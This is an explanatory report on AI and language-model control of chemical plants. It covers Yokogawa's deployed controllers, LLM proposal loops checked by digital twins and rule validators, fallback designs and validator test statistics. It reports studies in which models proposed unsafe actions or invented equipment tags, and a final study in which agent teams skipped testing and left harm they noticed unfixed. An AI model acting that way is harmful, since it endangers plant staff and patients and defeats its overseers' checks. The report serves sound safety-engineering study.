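The AI's unusual behaviour also made it hard to know when to intervene. Plant staff say that the AI can operate two valves at the same time, which a person cannot, and that they have learned from moves no human would have considered. An operator therefore can't assume that a strange move is a mistake. It may save steam, though it may also be the first sign of a malfunction.

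Operators used to adjust the column every 15 minutes, so there was probably time to phone for permission before stopping the AI, but there might not be during a fast upset. Before switching the AI on, a plant company can tell operators in writing that they may stop it without asking, and set a level or temperature at which they must. Stopping the AI also shouldn't count against them, even if it turns out to have been working properly.

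Plant staff say that operators are now comfortable with the AI. That is good for their stress levels, but it may also make them slower to notice when the AI goes wrong. If they switch it off, they have to control the valves by hand, perhaps after four years with little practice. The companies do not say whether operators still train for manual control.

The Japanese electricity company Kansai Electric has also raised this concern about its own automation. In *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of industrial safety projects from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, it says it still relies on veterans' know-how to respond to accidents and worries that automating routine work will erode technical skill. Its remedy is to add notes to its manuals that explain the key points of a task as well as the steps. Such notes are easy to add and worth having, but they can't replace practice at controlling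 a real or simulated column.

### Several controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since installed a larger system at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated FKDPP controllers, which Yokogawa calls agents, run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with amine and uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. As at Yokkaichi, engineers trained the AI on a simulator and tested it before connecting it to the plant's control system. They introduced it in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until it controlled the core process.

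Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. It doesn't give the number of interventions before and after, so it isn't possible to tell how much work the AI saved. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa published these results in October 2025.

Even an exact number would be hard to interpret without the reasons for the interventions. The phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that operators sometimes hold back when they would like to step in. A fall in manual intervention could therefore mean that the AI needs less help, or that people are less willing to overrule it. To tell which, a company could record each time an operator stops the AI or asks to, along with the reason and the outcome.

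This kind of control is becoming a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's control system with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026. Buyers will need to decide what the AI may control, who may stop it and how long operators should review its suggestions before it takes control.

### Disturbances, but no reported faults

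Almost all of the evidence about Yokkaichi and Fadhili comes from Yokogawa and its customers. The Japanese government subsidised the Yokkaichi trial, but the government's casebook reports what the companies told it. The project's leaders at JSR and Yokogawa knew the safety issues well, having served together on a committee that wrote government guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety. That makes their account more credible, but it isn't an independent check. ENEOS Materials appears to be satisfied, since it has invested in a second AI control project. It said in *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), a progress report to a council of government and industry, that it had started the project and was preparing the training data.

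The larger limitation is that the changes the AI had to handle, in the weather, the feed and the supply of waste heat, were disturbances rather than faults. Yokogawa says its AI can cope "to a certain extent" with situations it has not met before, but the published examples do not include a stuck valve or a faulty sensor. Sakura says there were no model-related problems, but not whether any equipment failed during those four years or, if so, who dealt with it. The action plan in ENEOS Materials' progress report also lists automatic optimisation of operating conditions separately from automatic control when something abnormal happens.

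Elsewhere in the ENEOS group, ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks run an AI with a broader aim on a butadiene unit at the Kawasaki refinery. According to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*, it uses 363 sensors and has been in continuous operation since January 2023. In METI's casebook, ENEOS says it wants AI to take over round-the-clock monitoring and the decisions that prevent abnormal conditions. However, the result the two companies announced was better economy and efficiency than manual operation.

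If the level instrument at Yokkaichi gave a false reading, the AI might hold the column steadily at the wrong level. If a valve stuck, the AI might keep sending new settings that were within the fixed limits but had no effect. Unless the engineers had prepared the AI for such faults, the alarms, interlocks and operators would have to handle them.

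## Language models checked by simulation in the mixing-module experiment

Fixed limits suited the two valves at Yokkaichi, but a language model can propose many kinds of action on many pieces of equipment. Nobody can test every proposal in advance, so the alternative is to check each one when it arrives. Gill and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a simulated set of tanks with a clogged pipe. A language model proposed actions, and software tested them on a digital twin before passing them on.

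### Four tanks and a clogged pipe

The experiment used a computer simulation of a mixing module, which other researchers had published for testing AI on faults. The module is a small unit that fills three tanks and then empties them one after another into a fourth. A pump moves the liquid, eight valves direct it, and sensors measure levels, pressures and flow. The simulation could imitate a clogged pipe, a leak or a weakening pump. Gill and colleagues chose the clog, for which the correct remedy was to increase the pump's power.

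They split the operator's job among four agents, each a program with one task, and placed them around the digital twin:

1. The monitoring agent reads the sensors and looks for departures from normal operation.
2. The action agent, a language model, receives the readings and a description of the plant. It proposes valve and pump settings.
3. The digital twin applies these settings and calculates how the module would respond.
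4. The validation agent, a script with fixed rules, checks the actions and the pump power.
5. If the script accepts the settings, they go to the plant. If it rejects them, the reprompting agent, which also uses a language model, receives the reported problems and suggests new settings for the twin to try.

The cycle repeats until the fourth tank reaches its target level. The model's prompt describes the module's purpose and layout, the normal nine-step sequence and the current readings. It also includes a request for the model to write out its reasoning, so that people can follow the decision later.

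It is unclear how much of the diagnosis the model did. Gill and colleagues write that it had to detect the clogged pipe from the sensor readings, but in their published algorithm the action agent also receives the fault type, which would make the task much easier.

### Results for three ways of describing the plant

The researchers also compared ways of describing a plant to a language model: plain text, the simulation's program code (written in Modelica) and engineering drawings. The drawings were a piping diagram and a state machine, which is a chart of the plant's operating steps and the permitted moves between them. They tested each version with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each run called for 15 actions.

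| Model | Plant description | Correct actions | Missed pump actions | Wrong valve actions | Reprompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Code | 12 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Drawings | 14 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Text | 13 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 12 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Drawings | 13 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Both models needed the fewest reprompts with plain text and did worst with code. The researchers suspect the models had seen little Modelica during training. Code was also the most expensive option. With GPT-4o it used about 81,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), compared with 16,000 for text.

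The scores may overstate how well the models handled the fault. The 15 actions apparently included routine filling and emptying of tanks. All 11 missed actions involved the pump, and the remedy for the clog was to increase pump power. A model could therefore have scored 12 by running the normal sequence well, even if it handled the fault badly.

Some errors also seem to have remained after the check. GPT-4o with plain text needed one reprompt but finished with no errors, which suggests the table counts actions after correction. If so, the wrong valve actions and missed pump actions were still there when the loop ended, either because the script accepted them or because the retries ran out. Gill and colleagues don't report which.

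The experiment covered one module and one fault, which had a single known remedy. The researchers wanted a method for unknown faults, but the simulation already contained this one. They also set the models to give the same answer to the same prompt and did fewer runs for that reason, so the results show little about how performance varies. Because the plant was a simulation, the test could not show what happens when real equipment behaves differently from its digital twin. Newer models have since outperformed both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers write that process plants need higher reliability than the models achieved.

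### What happens when the retries run out

Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that takes over after a set number of failed attempts and can shut the plant down or call for manual intervention. Their published algorithm instead sends the latest proposal to the plant when the attempts run out, even though that proposal has just failed its check. The instruction is "Force execution: Pass current action to plant (fallback)".

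This line determines whether the check is a safeguard. If a rejection always blocks an action, a bad proposal can reach the plant only when the validator wrongly approves it. With forced execution, a bad proposal can also reach the plant when the model keeps failing to fix it, even if the validator rejects it every time. The check then improves most proposals but cannot stop those the model is unable to fix.

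Language models tend to repeat their mistakes, so forced execution would be more common than if each attempt were independent. With independent attempts and a validator that rejects one proposal in five, four rejections in a row would happen only once in 625 cases. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a simulated reactor with its cooling valve stuck nearly shut. The model failed in six of ten runs, mostly because it used up its five reprompts, and none of the runs that needed a reprompt succeeded. In that test a fixed control policy took over. Under the 2025 algorithm, most of those six runs would have ended with a rejected setpoint going to a reactor short of cooling.

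Forced execution may be there to keep the simulation running so that researchers can score the whole sequence, and in a simulation it can't hurt anyone. But an engineer who copied the algorithm for real equipment would copy forced execution too. A companion paper, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), has a similar gap. It describes a safety override that hands control to a cautious fixed policy or a person, but in its tests the software used the last proposed path or the best available setting when the attempts ran out.

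The designs tested in 2026 have proper fallbacks:

| Test | Attempts allowed | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, clogged pipe | A set number | The latest proposal goes to the plant |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, two heaters | A set number | The best available setting goes to the heaters |
| Vyas and colleagues, stirred-tank reactor | Five reprompts | A fixed control policy takes over |
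| Vyas and Mercangöz, 20 fault scenarios | Four proposals | No new action, though one simulation-based validator may send the best proposal if it beats doing nothing |
| Alhazmi, simulated chemical plant | Two proposals | No new action |

Taking no action can be unsafe, because the fault remains and may trip the plant. Handing over to an operator works only if enough time is left. If the operator is allowed the usual 20 minutes to respond and the plant would trip in 25, the software has five minutes to find an answer. Gill and colleagues list a time limit among their requirements, but their algorithm limits only the number of attempts. A plant company would need both limits. It should also give the operator the rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them, which may save some of the diagnostic work.

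### The loop in three equations

In their 2026 tutorial, Vyas and colleagues set out the same loop in general form, for engineers who want to adapt it to their own plants. Its first equation builds the prompt:

pₜ = Φ(xₜ, fₜ, R(K, xₜ, fₜ), hₜ)

Here xₜ is the state of the plant at time t, and fₜ is the monitoring software's information about the fault. K is a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the plant's equipment, limits and procedures. R retrieves the relevant facts from it, and hₜ is the feedback from earlier rejections. Φ combines all of this into the prompt pₜ.

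The second equation produces a proposal:

âₜ ~ π(· | pₜ), with âₜ in A

The language model π samples a proposed action âₜ from a range of possible answers, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. A is the set of actions the designers allow, such as changing a setpoint or starting a standby pump. The ordinary control loops still move the valves.

The third equation gives the verdict:

zₜ = V(xₜ, âₜ, K, M)

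V is the validator, and M is the model it uses to judge the action, which is either a set of permitted transitions or a digital twin. The action goes ahead only if zₜ is "accept". Otherwise, the reason for the rejection is added to hₜ and the loop repeats until the attempts run out and an engineered fallback takes over.

The "execution authority" that the language model lacks belongs to V and M, and therefore to the people who wrote the rules, built the twin and decided what counts as acceptable.

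The fault fₜ appears in the first equation but not separately in the third, so the validator has to get it from the plant state or the twin. If the twin still models a clean heat exchanger, the validator will approve actions that a fouled exchanger cannot support. If the same mistaken diagnosis goes into both the prompt and the twin, the proposal and the check will share the error.

### Rule-based and simulation-based checks

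The tutorial matches the type of check to the type of recovery. In the mixing module, recovery means choosing a route through a fixed set of operating steps, for example by emptying a tank through a bypass pump. A rule-based validator suits this pattern because it can confirm that the next step is reachable, that the named equipment exists, and that the valves and pumps fit the chosen step. These checks take almost no computation, so the system can retry many times, but they catch only the errors their rules cover.

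In a continuously running reactor, recovery usually means adjusting setpoints. Vyas and colleagues recommend simulating these changes, because a range check cannot show whether the plant can reach the new value. The validator copies the plant's current state into the twin, applies the change and runs the model forward. It can then check how long the plant would spend outside its limits, how soon it would recover, whether the recovery would last and whether any valve would reach the end of its travel. Each simulation takes time, so retries must be few.

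In many plants, a fault may require both kinds of recovery in sequence, first a different operating mode and then new setpoints within that mode. The software has to track which stage it has reached, or it may treat a bad setpoint as evidence that it chose the wrong mode.

The quality of the feedback also affects the number of retries. A message that gives the limit, the size of the violation and the valve involved helps a model more than a bare rejection. Vyas and colleagues suggest stopping when the same type of failure keeps recurring, rather than after a fixed number of attempts. For slow changes, they add monitoring that compares the plant's behaviour with the twin's prediction after the action has started.

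Vyas and Mercangöz later compared simulation with fixed rules as checks on their simulated reactor and distillation column. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that could make a new decision every five minutes. With no check on the model's proposals, the plant stopped in 9 of 20 fault scenarios. It stopped in 5 with simulation, 5 with fixed rules and 6 with both. When a second call to the same model judged the proposals, the plant stopped in 11. Besides checking equipment names and ranges, the rules required each proposal to cite real plant data, identify the hazard and follow the operating procedures.

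The simulation-based validator simulated the next 30 minutes. It preferred a proposal that brought the plant back to normal for at least two minutes without crossing a protective limit or causing a new high-priority alarm. The version that combined rules with simulation instead rejected any action that crossed a limit or made the lowest safety margin more than 0.2 worse than doing nothing. The margin is 1 at normal conditions and 0 at the limit, so if the normal pressure is 3 bar and the limit is 4 bar, a pressure of 3.5 bar has a margin of 0.5.

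The comparison favored simulation, because the twin was an exact copy of the plant, including its current faults, and the plant's clock stopped while the software worked. Even so, simulation did no better than rules with this model. The researchers ran each combination only once, and the set-ups differed in their fallbacks, so the gap between five stops and six means little. But the result suggests that a plant company should write good rules before it pays for a detailed twin.

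### A worked example with a fouled reactor

The two checks can disagree in a case like the following, which uses made-up numbers for a stirred-tank reactor like the one in the tutorial. The reaction releases 100 kW of heat. Fouling has cut the cooling system's maximum heat removal to 85 kW, and the cooling valve is already fully open. The remaining 15 kW heats the contents of the tank. If the contents need 4,000 kJ to warm by 1 °C, roughly the figure for a tonne of water, the temperature rises by about 0.2 °C a minute, or nearly 7 °C in half an hour.

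| Proposal | Heat released | Cooling available | Rule check | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old temperature setpoint | 100 kW | 85 kW | Passes, because the setpoint is within its range | Fails, because the temperature keeps rising |
| Cut the feed by 20% | 80 kW | 85 kW | Passes | Passes, because there is 5 kW of cooling to spare |

The example assumes that heat release scales with feed, so the smallest cut that stops the rise is 15%. A real reactor would respond more gradually, because material already in the tank keeps reacting, and the reaction would speed up as the temperature rose. A good twin would include both effects.

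Whether the 20% cut passes also depends on the acceptance criteria. Suppose the temperature is already 3 °C too high when the lower heat release takes effect. With 5 kW to spare, the reactor needs 40 minutes to cool back down, so a validator that requires recovery within 30 minutes would reject the cut. A 25% cut leaves 10 kW to spare and brings the temperature back in 20 minutes, but it reduces production further. The plant company has to decide in advance which cut it prefers.

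The twin's estimate of the fouling also has to be accurate. If the true cooling capacity is 78 kW instead of 85 kW, the 20% cut passes in the twin but leaves 2 kW of surplus heat in the real reactor. The temperature then rises by about 1.8 °C an hour, slowly enough for an operator to miss at first. Monitoring after the action would reveal the error, because the twin predicted a fall in temperature.

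A simple rule could have rejected the old setpoint without any simulation, by disallowing temperature setpoints while the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is rising. Simulation is more useful for combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, if the twin includes the fault. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their twin can test actions only against faults that someone has already modelled.

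### Companion tests and simpler tools

The same research group tested the loop on two simpler problems. In Vyas and Mercangöz's first 2025 test, a language model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through randomly generated state machines. Each had 4 to 25 states and up to 300 permitted moves. The paper's abstract gives 180 state machines, but the results cover 20 at each of ten sizes, or 200 in total.

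GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five reprompts. Llama 3.2, a small open model, succeeded only 30% of the time on the two largest sizes. It often proposed a route that the validator had already rejected, despite an instruction not to. The best routes averaged two or three moves, and a standard search algorithm would find them without error. The test therefore shows that capable models can follow a map of permitted moves, but it does not show that a plant needs a language model to do this.

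The second test used a laboratory rig with two small electric heaters. A fan kept cooling one of them, and the model had to hold their average temperature at a setpoint. An ordinary PID controller did better, with an average error of 0.76 degrees on the real rig, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5. On a digital twin of the rig, the average errors were 0.21 for PID, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

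Some of the models' errors came from mistakes about physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. In another, a model ignored heat loss. When Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's own temperature predictions with a proper calculation, the difference grew to 3.3 degrees after 30 seconds. This is a good reason to use a simulator for the calculation.

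The models were also slow, taking 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds to reach a decision on the real rig. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so the temperatures the models were using were out of date. This led to more rejections, which caused further delay.

An earlier test shows the same problem. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz asked four models to do the job of a household thermostat, switching a heater off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. Reprompting raised GPT-3.5's share of correct decisions from 60% to 85%, but it made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which was already above 99%. GPT-4 made the right decision 96% of the time after reprompting, but it controlled the temperature worst of the four because it answered too slowly.

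The tutorial's advice on speed follows from such results. Vyas and colleagues think a model in the cloud is fast enough when the process allows tens of seconds for each decision. For tighter limits, they recommend running a model on site or storing answers in advance, and they leave fast control to conventional loops. They advise against using language models at all when existing rules solve the problem, when the plant must react within milliseconds, or when the possible faults are few enough for engineers to program a response to each. The heater tests and the state machines arguably meet at least one of these conditions, as does the clogged pipe if more pump power is always the right response.

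### Newer models and more faults

The 2026 follow-up by Vyas and colleagues comes closest to repeating the mixing-module experiment. They rebuilt the module in Python and ran each of five faults ten times per model, using GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-4.1 mini. This time the monitoring software identified the fault for the model. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o mini in 41. The published totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, appear to include ten runs per model without a fault.

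Both models handled the clogged pipe in all ten runs, although the problem was not quite the same in the rebuilt module. According to the tutorial, the correct response there is to switch to a bypass pump rather than increase the main pump's power.

When the main pump was weakening, GPT-4o mini switched on everything it needed but often switched on the main pump as well. When a sensor was faulty, it often chose the bypass although the normal route still worked. Reprompting fixed 44% of the runs that needed correction with the weakening pump, 33% with the faulty sensor, and all of them with the other three faults. The researchers conclude that feedback corrects slips but doesn't help a model that has misunderstood the fault.

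On the stirred-tank reactor, the newer GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o mini in 23. But with fouling, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4.1 mini in 8.

Alhazmi's study used models from 2026 on a different and much larger simulated plant. Its main model, Claude Sonnet-5, kept the plant running in all 39 runs, and did so again when Alhazmi removed the validator. Over 468 decisions, the validator had rejected only three of the model's proposals, all because the steps were slightly too large. One likely reason is that the model could test its ideas in a simulator before proposing them. The other models had more rejections, up to 27 for GLM-5.2.

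Better models may therefore need the validator less often, but this doesn't make it unnecessary. Alhazmi's simulator worked from the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it, which no real twin does. Even so, the simulation check vetoed only two proposals in the study, both in a run that tripped anyway. The check covered only the next six hours, too short to show the slow build-up behind the study's three trips. Alhazmi recommends checking sequences of actions and handing control to fixed logic or an operator when the plant stops behaving as predicted.

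These tests measured correct actions, successful runs and plant stops. No control-room operators took part, and none of the tests measured how much work the software would save an operator.

### What the decision record should contain

If a checked action goes wrong, investigators need to know what the software did and why. Gill and colleagues logged the plant's state, the actions, the token use and the number of reprompts at each step. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues go further and call a full decision record for every proposal "non-negotiable for industrial use", apart from any records the law requires.

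The record should also identify the version of the language model. Providers can change a cloud model without notice, and the new version may respond differently to the same fault. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the version and replaying a set of recorded faults before each update. They would judge the new version by whether its proposals pass the validator, even if its wording differs from the old answers.

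A model's explanation of its own decision is weaker evidence than plant data. The rule-based validator that Vyas and Mercangöz tested required the model to support each proposal with measurements, alarms or other entries from a trusted log, and did not accept the model's own diagnosis as evidence. The software linked the log entries so that later changes could be detected. In some tests, it also kept the full exchanges with the model, including rejected plans.

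For an accident investigation, a plant company would also need a record of the twin's prediction and settings, and of the rules in force at the time. The record should show whether the action passed its check or went ahead as a fallback, which is essential with an algorithm like the one from 2025. It should also show when the system alerted an operator and what the operator could see. In the reactor example, the record would show that the twin's prediction was based on 85 kW of cooling when only 78 kW was available. Investigators could then ask who was responsible for keeping the twin up to date.

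## Fixed rules that screen AI proposals against the piping diagram

A digital twin needs constant upkeep, but most plants already have a simpler model in the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), a drawing of a unit's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments, each labelled with a tag. It shows what exists and how it is connected, but contains no live temperatures or flows. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) used fixed rules to check a language model's proposals against such diagrams.

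### The model proposes and ordinary code decides

Schall's design has four layers. The language model works only in the monitoring layer, where it can observe the plant and make proposals but cannot send commands. Separate agents running ordinary program code handle verification and execution. This code always returns the same result for the same proposal, diagram and rules, so investigators can reproduce a decision after an accident.

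Other software gathers the plant's current state, recent measurements, the diagram and the written operating procedures, and turns them into text for the model. Schall compared four versions of the system, from a basic one to the full pipeline, and reports that each added component helped.

The framework is called Autonomous Action Execution, yet Schall describes it as advisory, and Alhazmi lists it among designs that keep the language model strictly advisory. Before copying it, a plant company would need to know whether an operator decides to act on each proposal that passes the validator. If so, the operator may still notice a mistake the validator missed. If the execution code acts by itself, only the plant's interlocks and safety systems are left to catch what the rules miss, so the rules have to be much better.

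### One proposal, five checks

Schall's validator checks four things on the diagram and then consults a list of forbidden actions. The example below applies these checks to the reactor whose cooling valve has stuck nearly shut. The tags and the detailed rules are made up. The language model proposes moving the feed valve, FV-101, from 60% to 40% open.

| Check | What the code looks up | The proposal for FV-101 | A proposal that would fail |
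|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tag exist? | The tags on the diagram | Passes, because FV-101 is the feed valve | Closing FV-110, which the model invented |
| Can the control system move it? | Whether the item has an actuator, such as a motor | Passes, because compressed air drives FV-101 | Closing HV-103, which only a person on site can turn |
| Does the action fit the fail state? | The position the valve takes if it loses air or power | Passes, because FV-101 fails closed and the move is in that direction | Closing the cooling-water valve, which fails open |
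| What lies downstream? | Everything the pipes lead to from the valve | Passes, because the reactor and the pump after it can run at a lower flow | Closing FV-101 completely, which would eventually run that pump dry |
| Is the action forbidden? | A list written for the scenario | Passes, because the list allows feed cuts | Turning off the emergency cooling |

The first two checks are simple lookups that guard against invented component names, which Vyas and colleagues warn language models may produce. The third check uses each valve's fail state, which engineers choose when they design the plant so that losing air or power leaves it as safe as possible. Moving a valve away from its fail state isn't always wrong, though. Operators have to open a fail-closed feed valve to start the plant, so a rule that suits an emergency could block a normal start-up.

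For the fourth check, the code treats the diagram as a network and follows the pipes from the valve. This could help with mistakes like the one at Toledo, where operators opened a naphtha valve to a gas plant that they thought of as out of service. An open bypass led from there to the fuel gas drum and the furnaces. A search from the naphtha valve on an accurate diagram would have reached the furnaces.

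The diagram shows a bypass whether it is open or shut, so a search that ignored valve positions would give the same warning every day, and people would soon stop reading it. To be useful, the check would need the current position of each valve, including the ones that field operators turn by hand. It would also need to search upstream. If FV-101 closed completely, the pump that supplies it might overheat from pumping against a closed valve, and a search that only went downstream would miss that pump.

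Someone has to write the list of forbidden actions for each scenario, so this last check catches only what that person thought to forbid. It is also the only one of the five that might limit the size of a change. In the example, moving FV-101 to 4% instead of 40% would pass the other four checks, even though it would almost stop production.

None of the checks tests the diagnosis, so the feed cut would still pass if the real fault were a bad thermometer.

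### Limits and timing

Other rules can fill some of these gaps. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent for a test plant that dries air to a frost point near -40 °C. All of its commands go through the same fixed code, which checks that the tag is on the list for that run, that the value is within its range and that nobody has recently changed something on the plant by hand. The code then limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforces a waiting time between changes. After writing a value, it reads the value back. It records every command, including those it refuses.

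The check for recent human action is a simple way to protect an operator's authority. Without it, the AI could immediately reverse an operator's correction to a setpoint. Reading the value back is also useful, but it only confirms that the control system has the new setpoint, and a stuck valve could still fail to move.

Limits on total change catch small moves that add up to a large one, which single-step checks miss, but they can't ensure that the moves are sensible. Alhazmi's validator already had step limits, waiting times and a maximum number of actions, and three runs still tripped. In one, the model misdiagnosed a change in feed composition as a sticking valve and changed four level setpoints before it turned on the controls that could have helped. In another, the model first gave the right diagnosis, then switched to a loss of feed that had not happened, and the moves that followed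 were all of a permitted kind and size.

The rules and the diagram can also be wrong. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes the same problem with data for European railway signalling. The checker cannot stop a type of error that no rule covers, and a faulty rule lets errors through. The paper leaves the review of rules to people. In a process plant, they would also have to compare the diagram with the pipes, because no check on the diagram can detect a bypass that somebody added but never drew.

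### Five scenarios, 43 crafted proposals and 50 model runs

Schall tested the system on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and that researchers still use as a benchmark. Alhazmi used a revised version of it. The best and worst results came from the other two scenarios, PolyReactor and Dryer. The model invented nothing in one and proposed safety violations 70% of the time in the other.

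One experiment used 43 proposals designed to test the validator. The validator caught every error it was meant to catch, which included structural errors that the diagram can reveal and actions on the forbidden list. In another experiment, a language model generated the proposals over 50 runs. It proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the validator again caught every invalid proposal of the types it covered.

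The second experiment is good evidence for having a validator, but it gives only a rough idea of how often a model goes wrong. If the fifty runs were divided equally among the five scenarios, each scenario had ten, and seven unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The rate also depends on the model and on the actions it can choose. Alhazmi's main model, which could choose only from a short menu of setpoints and prepared procedures, had almost none of its proposals rejected.

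### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a validator misses a fraction m of unsafe proposals. If n unsafe proposals are drawn at random and independently, the chance that it catches them all is (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians often quote the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%, which they call the 95% upper bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 43, the bound is about 6.7%. A validator that misses one unsafe proposal in 15 would still get through such a test without a miss about one time in 20. This assumes that all 43 proposals were faulty. If only 30 were faulty and the rest tested for false alarms, the bound would be 9.5%.

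The practical effect of a 6.7% miss rate would depend on how often the model makes unsafe proposals. The table assumes that the validator accepts every safe proposal.

| Proposals that are unsafe | All proposals that are unsafe and accepted | Accepted proposals that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 4.7% | 13.6% |

These are upper limits, and the true figures could be far lower, but a test with no failures on 43 proposals is too small to rule them out. If 30% of proposals were unsafe and there were five decisions a day, unsafe actions in 2% of decisions would mean one every ten days.

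The last column matters most to an operator, who sees only proposals that have passed. It also applies to software that reruns the model until a proposal passes, if each attempt is independent. A model that is usually wrong then has several chances to produce an error the validator can't detect.

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a validator needs 299 trials without a miss. If it misses one, the number rises to 473. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a miss.

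Crafted proposals are weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because they are not a random sample of the errors a model would make. The person who writes the tests is likely to think of the same errors as the person who wrote the rules, particularly if they are the same person. Repeating similar tests doesn't add much either. If the code compares each tag with a list, twenty invented tags test the same few lines twenty times. Schall's result is therefore good evidence that the rules work as intended, but it does not show how often they would miss errors in a real plant.

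The 50 model runs are more realistic because the model made those errors by itself, but there were fewer of them. With ten runs per scenario, one proposal per run and error rates between 10% and 70%, the validator would have checked between 11 and 29 unsafe proposals. Catching all of them gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 24% for 11 proposals and 10% for 29.

Errors that no rule covers are probably a bigger problem. Schall limits the claim of no misses to "covered failure modes". Suppose 30% of proposals are unsafe, and a fifth of those are unsafe in ways the rules don't cover, such as a feed cut that is far too small. Then 6% of all proposals would be unsafe and accepted, even if the code worked perfectly. That is three times the 2% in the table, and tests on covered errors would not reveal it, no matter how many were run.

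A plant company could measure the validator's overall miss rate by collecting a model's proposals for a random selection of faults and having engineers judge each one without knowing the validator's verdict. If 30% were unsafe, the company would need about 1,000 proposals to get 299 unsafe ones. At ten minutes each, judging them would take one engineer about 167 hours, or a month. The faults would have to vary, because proposals about the same stuck valve are not independent trials. A new language model might make different kinds of error, and the company would then have to repeat at least part of the test.

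Shared tests would let plants and vendors divide the work of testing. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for recording and judging proposed actions in industry, and demonstrates it with two profiles. Nobody has yet used it to broadly compare independently developed systems across plants and vendors.

### Good proposals that the rules reject

A test of a validator needs sound proposals as well as faulty ones, because a validator that rejected everything would also catch every error but would be useless. Vyas and Mercangöz similarly warn that overly strict conditions can block an action that would have helped. The fault then continues while the software looks for another action.

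In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a validator simulated a distillation column for 30 minutes and applied nine fixed limits to the result. It intervened 590 times in the main tests. In 534 of those cases, the column's normal target lay exactly on a safety limit, which left no room for even a small deviation. At one stage, rounding errors alone counted as violations, and Rosenthal had to add a tolerance.

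The same validator also corrected 318 harmful proposals (the two counts overlap), so it is better to keep it and choose the operating targets and limits together, with a gap between them. The same applies to rules based on the diagram. A rule against closing any valve that feeds a running pump would prevent some accidents, but if it didn't distinguish partial from full closure, it would also prevent the modest feed cut in the reactor example.

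Staff could also switch off a validator that often rejects valid proposals, as staff at the plant in the AIChE bulletin did with protections that got in the way of production.

### A second language model as the validator

A second language model could, in principle, catch errors that fixed rules miss. It can read a procedure written in ordinary prose and might detect when a diagnosis doesn't fit the measurements. Engineers also wouldn't have to write rules for every plant.

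Vyas and Mercangöz found that checking Llama 3.2's proposals against fixed rules cut plant stops by almost half compared with using no validator. When a language-model judge checked the proposals instead, the plant stopped in two more scenarios than with no validator. That difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the judge helped this model.

Research on teams of AI agents suggests one reason to be wary. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had a single agent and, separately, a team of one manager and eight programmers write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals with the data provided, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

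The teams usually made worse choices than the single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, so better models did not eliminate the problem.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers, who had to approve each programmer's work before it counted as finished. They tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

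Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, explained much of this result. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software or to fix harm they noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to give the team a written safety specification.

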